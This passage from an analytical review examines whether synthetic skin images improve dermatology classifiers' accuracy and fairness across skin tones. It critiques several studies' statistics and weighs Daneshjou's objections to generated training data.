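| Skin type | Always "benign", whole of DDI | Real images only | With synthetic images | Method | Gain in points (95% interval) |
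|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST I–II | 76.4% | 73.1% | 80.0% | In-then-outpainting | 6.9 (1.2 to 13.1) |
| FST III–IV | 69.3% | 70.0% | 81.9% | Inpainting | 11.9 (5.6 to 17.8) |
| FST V–VI | 76.8% | 76.9% | 84.4% | Inpainting | 7.5 (2.8 to 13.8) |

Before the team added any synthetic images, the classifier was already more accurate on dark skin (FST V–VI, 76.9%) than on light skin (FST I–II, 73.1%), so there was no accuracy gap against dark skin to close. After the team added them, accuracy rose for every group, and dark skin's lead grew from 3.8 to 4.4 points.

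Accuracy can rise in every group without closing the gap between them. Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of light-skinned patients and 60% of dark-skinned ones, and new training images raise these figures to 90% and 70%. Dark-skinned patients are better off, but the gap is still 20 points. It shrinks only if accuracy rises more for dark skin than for light skin. In this experiment the two gains were 7.5 and 6.9 points, a difference equivalent to one answer in 160.

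No gap appeared at the start because the 560 training images included 175 real photographs of FST V–VI skin, almost as many as the 176 of FST I–II. Daneshjou and colleagues had already found in 2022 that fine-tuning on real DDI images closes the gap between light and dark skin. The 2023 experiment started with that remedy in place and tested what synthetic images could add to it. To find out whether synthetic images can close a gap, a team would have to train a model on many images of light skin and few of dark skin, confirm that it is less accurate on dark skin, and then add the synthetic images.

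A newer study, *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión and Norouzi, 2026), found the same starting pattern with a different classifier. Trained on real DDI images, the classifier was 83.3% accurate on light skin, 74.6% on medium and 89.7% on dark. Trained on synthetic images alone, it scored 88.9%, 84.1% and 86.0%. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 15.1 points to 4.8, partly because the classifier became less accurate on dark skin, where synthetic images were meant to help.

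It is also hard to tell how much the 2023 classifiers had learned about cancer. Based on the counts in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an early account of the DDI dataset, a program that always answered "benign" would be right about 76% or 77% of the time on light and dark skin, and 73.9% of the time across the whole dataset. The classifiers trained only on real images scored almost exactly 73.9% on medium and dark skin, and a little less on light skin.

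The comparison is only approximate because the main text does not give the share of malignant lesions among the 96 test images. If the team drew the images at random, the share should be near that of the whole collection. If they balanced benign and malignant lesions, 77% accuracy would be much more impressive. The 2022 study reported sensitivity and ROC-AUC, either of which would resolve this uncertainty, but the 2023 text reports only accuracy. The gain on dark skin could therefore come from more cancers found, fewer false alarms, or both.

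All six accuracies in the table are consistent with five runs on 32 images, and the gains amount to two to four more correct answers per group in an average run. Repeating the training reduces the effect of chance in training but does not add patients. An accuracy of 80% on 32 images is compatible with a true figure from about 63% to 90%. The team also selected the gains from twelve possible comparisons (two methods, with and without transforms, in three groups), and no single method produced all three gains. DDI has 656 images of 570 patients, and the paper describes dividing it by image, so photographs of the same person may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

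Correction for multiple testing is meant to address that kind of selection, but the paper's report of it seems to contain an editing error. It states that only one comparison remained significant after correction, with accuracies of 31.3% and 17.9%. These are very unlikely to be DDI results, because guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% and the other accuracies quoted are all 70% or higher. They fit the nine-way task, since the difference between them matches the largest gain in the saturation experiment to within rounding, and the adjusted p-value, 0.00053, is identical. The DDI figure also has the same caption, word for word, as the saturation figure.

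So the team almost certainly carried a sentence over from one experiment to the other. Without that sentence, the paper identifies no DDI comparison that remained significant after correction. The intervals in the table exclude zero, so the improvements may well be real, but they are much weaker evidence than the nine-way results.

### Limits and conclusions

Sagers and colleagues studied nine conditions with a few hundred images each and one classifier design, and they acknowledge that larger collections or other designs might give different results. They also list the unconfirmed diagnoses in Fitzpatrick 17k and the coarseness of the Fitzpatrick scale as weaknesses. They could not rule out that Stable Diffusion's original training data included some of the Fitzpatrick 17k test images, though this is less of a concern for DDI, which people have to register to download.

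They also leave it to future work to measure how realistic the pictures are, for example by asking clinicians to tell them from photographs. In the pilot, people had discarded the obviously bad images, but with almost half a million pictures, nobody could have checked more than a sample. The classifier's accuracy is the only evidence that the average picture shows the disease it is labelled with.

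The paper appears to have remained a preprint, so journal reviewers seem not to have had the chance to question the stray comparison or the word "monotonic". Carrión and Norouzi still cited it as a preprint in July 2026, and they list its synthetic images as openly available.

The researchers conclude that synthetic images could be a "force-multiplier" for developers, but that collecting diverse real images is the most important step. They warn that training on mostly real images for some groups and mostly synthetic images for others could itself cause differences in performance. They still see a role for synthetic images, because reaching parity across hundreds of conditions, subtypes and body parts with photographs alone will remain difficult. They recommend trying them where there are enough reliable test data to measure the benefits and harms. This is hard to do for a disease with almost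 no photographs on dark skin, because images are scarce for testing as well as training.

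## Daneshjou's objections and the evidence on each

In March 2022, Eman Rezk, a machine-learning researcher at McMaster University in Canada, was on a team generating images of disease on dark skin to train a skin cancer classifier. Rezk told Wetsman that real photographs were "the ultimate solution" and that the generated ones were a stopgap until enough real ones existed. Rezk, Eltorki and El-Dakhakhni (2022) explained the urgency in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Diversity of Dermatological Skin Color Pathology*. People of colour tend to be diagnosed with melanoma at a later stage, and their five-year survival is 66.7%, compared with 92.5% for people with light skin. New textbooks and image libraries will help but take time.

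The team used style transfer, which is older than diffusion models. A program takes the lesion from a photograph of light skin and the colouring from a photograph of healthy dark skin, then adjusts a third image until it resembles both.

Daneshjou told Wetsman that she would rather see people "doing the hard work to create a diverse data set". She was uneasy about using synthetic images even temporarily, and gave four reasons.

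### Flaws that people cannot see

Generated images might contain quirks that people can't see but a classifier learns from. For example, if a generator left a faint texture in its pictures of cancer, the classifier could learn to detect that texture.

Alex DeGrave, Daneshjou and colleagues later showed that classifiers readily pick up incidental details. In an audit published in 2023, they used a generative model to alter skin images until a classifier labeled them differently, and had dermatologists describe what had changed. Some of the differences made medical sense, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion, but the classifiers also relied on hair and on how pink the skin was. They had learned to do this from real photographs, so excluding synthetic images does not prevent the problem. However, a generator can add new incidental details and repeat the same one in thousands of images.

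Checking generated images by eye is a poor safeguard. In *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection*, Rezk, Eltorki and El-Dakhakhni (2022) showed 45 real and 45 generated images to 54 people, 13 of them medical staff. The participants judged 62% of the generated images and 60% of the real ones to be real. The medical staff were no better than the others at spotting the generated images.

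Doctors can check whether a generated picture shows the right disease, but the result can be ambiguous. Eight dermatologists recognised basal cell carcinoma in 69% of their readings of Rezk's real photographs and 38% of their readings of the darkest generated ones, which they mostly mistook for melanoma. Each percentage comes from only 16 readings. Basal cell carcinoma is often pigmented in people of colour, and doctors sometimes confuse it with melanoma, so the generated pictures may have been wrong or realistically difficult.

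General-purpose generators make much more obvious mistakes. Lucie Joerg of Albany Medical College and colleagues tested several in a 2025 study covered by ConsultantLive's *Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Limited Diversity Observed in AI-Generated Dermatologic Images*. Only 10.2% of the images showed dark skin, and reviewers judged 15% of a sample to be accurate. Most developers who train classifiers would first fine-tune a generator on medical photographs, so these figures better reflect what the public gets than what a careful research team would use.

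Fine-tuning alone may not be enough. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 20 conditions from Fitzpatrick 17k and generated one synthetic image for each of 3,100 real training images. Images generated from text alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 29.3% to 25.6%, while those made by changing the disease in a real photograph raised it to 31.5%.

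A dermatologist then designed a checklist for each condition, covering the lesion's location, type, shape and size, colour, and texture. GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored pairs of generated pictures against the checklist, and the team trained the generator to produce pictures more like the better one in each pair. With images from the retrained generator, accuracy rose to 38.3%. A stronger classifier's accuracy also fell with the text-only images, from 49.9% to 47.7%, and rose with the checklist-trained ones, to 55.0%. Vaguer checklists, with one sentence per disease, produced much smaller gains.

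The harm from text-only images is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study by Sagers and colleagues, in which such images helped when real ones were scarce. Wang and colleagues found a small loss even with only about 15 real images per condition. Both teams used the same version of Stable Diffusion, but they fine-tuned it differently, and Sagers's team added ten synthetic images per real one, while Wang's added one. The effect of synthetic images evidently depends on details that a developer could easily get wrong.

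Because Wang and colleagues tested on real photographs, their gains suggest that the benefit of the medical content outweighed the harm from any hidden quirks. This is a fair reply to Daneshjou, but a checklist can only cover what a doctor knows to look for. Even with the best version of the generator, only 55.5% of the images that experts reviewed met three or more of the five criteria. The main results also combine all skin tones, so they could hide a flaw that mattered only on dark skin.

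Doctors can also filter the synthetic images one by one. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, describe a 2026 study by Nagi and colleagues in which paediatric dermatologists did this. Adding only the approved images worked better than adding the unfiltered set or using real images alone. Patients with dark skin benefited most, but there were only seven of them, and Nagi and colleagues call that result exploratory.

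### The need for real images to check against

Daneshjou's second objection was that researchers can only confirm that synthetic images work as well as real ones by comparing the two, and they lack real images of dark skin. If they have to find real images anyway, she asked, "why not just work on trying to get more real images?"

One reply is that testing may take fewer images than training. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 photographs, and the same photographs can be used to compare many generators and classifiers. But that covers only one disease in one group. Doing the same for 100 diseases on dark skin would take about 6,000 photographs, nearly three times as many as Fitzpatrick 17k has for FST V–VI. Narrowing the margin to five points would quadruple that number. The reply works for a common cancer, but much less well for the rare conditions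 where developers most want synthetic images.

Synthetic images cannot easily replace the missing test images either. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) describes a generator that produced melanoma pictures for each Fitzpatrick type, sex and age group, so that developers could check classifiers for bias. The pictures looked realistic, but the skin did not get darker as the requested Fitzpatrick type rose. A classifier could score equally well on all six types because the skin in the pictures was much the same.

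Researchers could also use automatic measures of image quality to decide which synthetic images to trust. Kumarasinghe and colleagues tested 16 such measures on 275,472 synthetic images of seven kinds of skin lesion. They used each measure to select training images, then compared the resulting classifier with one trained on a random selection. The most common measure, Fréchet Inception Distance, compares generated and real images using a network trained on everyday photographs. Selecting images with it produced the best classifier for vascular lesions but was no better than random selection for dermatofibroma, a benign growth. None of the measures worked for every type of lesion.

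The team did better by weighting the measures separately for each type. On real test images, this raised their main classifier's score by about 0.03 over random selection, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases more than false alarms. The improvement did not carry over to a second classifier. More importantly for Daneshjou's objection, the team used 2,003 real, labelled photographs to set the weights, so quality measures can make better use of real images but do not remove the need to collect them.

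### Real images for some groups, synthetic for others

Daneshjou was also concerned that a model trained on real images of one group and synthetic images of another might perform differently for each. For example, if nearly all of the dark-skin images came from a generator that draws the edges of lesions slightly too smoothly, the classifier would learn to associate dark skin with smoother edges than real patients' lesions have. If every group had the same share of synthetic images, the flaw would at least be less closely tied to skin tone.

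Sagers and colleagues repeated this warning in 2023 but did not test it, because none of their experiments used a larger share of synthetic images for one skin tone than for another. The 2022 pilot came closer to testing it, but did not compare accuracy on light and dark skin.

Rezk's team trained a classifier on almost exactly the mix that worried Daneshjou. About 84% of their real images showed light or intermediate skin, and they added generated versions with tan, brown and black skin. They then tested it on 607 real photographs with a wider range of skin tones. Accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, and ROC-AUC from 0.63 to 0.72. When they flipped and rotated the original photographs instead of adding generated ones, accuracy stayed at 56%.

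The jump in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 84% of the test images were malignant and a program that called every image malignant would have scored 84%. The rise in ROC-AUC is better evidence that the synthetic images helped. But the team did not report results by skin tone, so readers cannot tell whether dark-skinned patients benefited or whether the classifier worked equally well across skin tones.

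*From Majority to Minority* is more directly relevant. It reports that synthetic images improved diagnosis for minority skin types even when there were few or no real images of those groups in the training data. This is good evidence that mixing real and synthetic images can help the group with fewer images. But Daneshjou was concerned about unequal performance, and diagnosis can improve for one group while remaining less accurate than for others.

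The most favourable large study comes mainly from Google researchers. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used images of 27 skin conditions from patients in Hawaii and California. In their main dermatology experiment, they limited one sex to 100 or 1,000 images. They then generated equal numbers of images of both sexes and trained a classifier on three synthetic images for every real one. Most of the training images of the scarcer sex were therefore synthetic.

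In the version with at most 100 images, the classifier was 27.3% more sensitive, in relative terms, to three high-risk skin cancers than a baseline trained without synthetic images. On photographs from Australia, it was 63.5% more sensitive, and the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. Repeating the scarcer group's real images narrowed the gap only slightly. The generator had also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, which probably helped. A developer would have no such photographs for patients whom nobody has photographed.

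Ktena and colleagues also tested skin tone, but only on the American patients, because the other datasets had no skin-tone labels. For those patients, synthetic images "improved on or maintained" fairness, which is a much weaker result. Skin tone is probably a harder problem than sex, because most skin diseases look similar on men and women, but many change colour with the surrounding skin.

More recent studies that focus on skin tone are less encouraging. In *DermDiff*, Munia and Imran (2025) generated 60,000 images, split equally among light, medium and dark skin and between benign and malignant lesions. They compared classifiers trained on Fitzpatrick 17k, on the large ISIC archive of skin lesions, and on a mix of real and synthetic images. The table gives each classifier's ROC-AUC on DDI.

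| Training images | FST I–II | FST III–IV | FST V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| ISIC | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The mix did best on every skin tone, but it still did far worse on dark skin than on light. It scored 0.58 on dark skin, but DDI contains only 48 cancers on dark skin, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.67, and the classifier may have done no better than guessing. Two older classifiers had reached about 0.75 on dark skin after fine-tuning on real DDI images, though they had the advantage of training on Stanford's own photographs.

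Munia and Imran note that synthetic images did not improve accuracy. On dark skin, the mix scored 68% and the ISIC classifier scored 76%. But the ISIC classifier's scores for all three groups match what it would have got by labeling every lesion benign, so its higher accuracy is not evidence against synthetic images.

*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) added 808 synthetic dark-skin images to a collection of 17,728 images, 7.9% of which showed dark skin. Despite its title, the paper has no results by skin tone. Its classification test also included synthetic images, and the paper includes the caveat that the results do not confirm that the classifier would work on real patients.

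Carrión and Norouzi reduced the mismatch by training on synthetic images for every group. Their classifier narrowed the gap between groups and reached 86.4% accuracy on DDI, or 90.9% after fine-tuning on real images. This is the most promising of the recent results, but it depended on starting with a diverse collection of real images. The researchers expanded a dataset of 656 images more than 400-fold, and their method can place a rare lesion on a new skin tone from a single example.

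These studies make it plausible that synthetic images can help a group with few real images. But none of them shows a classifier trained on real light-skin images and synthetic dark-skin images reaching equal performance on real patients.

### The effect on data collection

Daneshjou's last objection was about researchers' behavior. If they can generate the images they need, she asked, "are you actually going to keep doing the work?"

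There seems to be no study of whether access to synthetic images makes researchers collect fewer real ones. Researchers who generate images generally say it should not. Ktena and colleagues write that their results are no reason to abandon data collection and that synthetic images should only complement it. Rezk's team planned to keep looking for new photographs of dark skin. These are statements of intent, but Daneshjou was asking what researchers would do once they felt less pressure to collect real images.

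Many of the studies from 2025 and 2026 still rely on Fitzpatrick 17k and DDI, which date from 2021 and 2022. This could mean that researchers are generating images instead of collecting them, or only that collection is slow. Collection has not stopped, since Wang and colleagues also tested their method on SCIN, a newer set of clinical photographs. Synthetic images could also increase the demand for real ones, because developers need real images to generate from and to test on. The objection is a reasonable prediction, but there is little evidence for or against it so far.

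### Daneshjou's later position

Six months after the interview, Daneshjou was still arguing for real images. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes her as saying that fine-tuning on part of her team's diverse dataset had let them "close the gap in performance". She and her colleague James Zou had made the dataset available so other researchers could do the same.

The 2023 paper she co-authored also gives priority to real images, but it describes synthetic ones as a potential "force-multiplier". In the 2022 interview, she had doubted whether anyone should use them even as a stopgap.

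She may have changed her mind after seeing the results, or she may have had a higher opinion of diffusion models than of Rezk's style transfer. She may also have agreed to wording she would not have chosen herself. The phrase "force-multiplier" came from the 2022 pilot by Sagers and colleagues, in which she had no part.

The published summaries of her public remarks in July and August 2026 do not settle the matter, because they do not mention synthetic images. The publishers prepared these summaries with the help of AI. She spoke about late diagnosis in patients with darker skin, the lack of dark skin in dermatology education, and the need for diverse datasets and to test models across skin tones during development. She also discussed her 2022 study. According to ConsultantLive, the algorithms in that study were not in clinical use at the time but were candidates for it.
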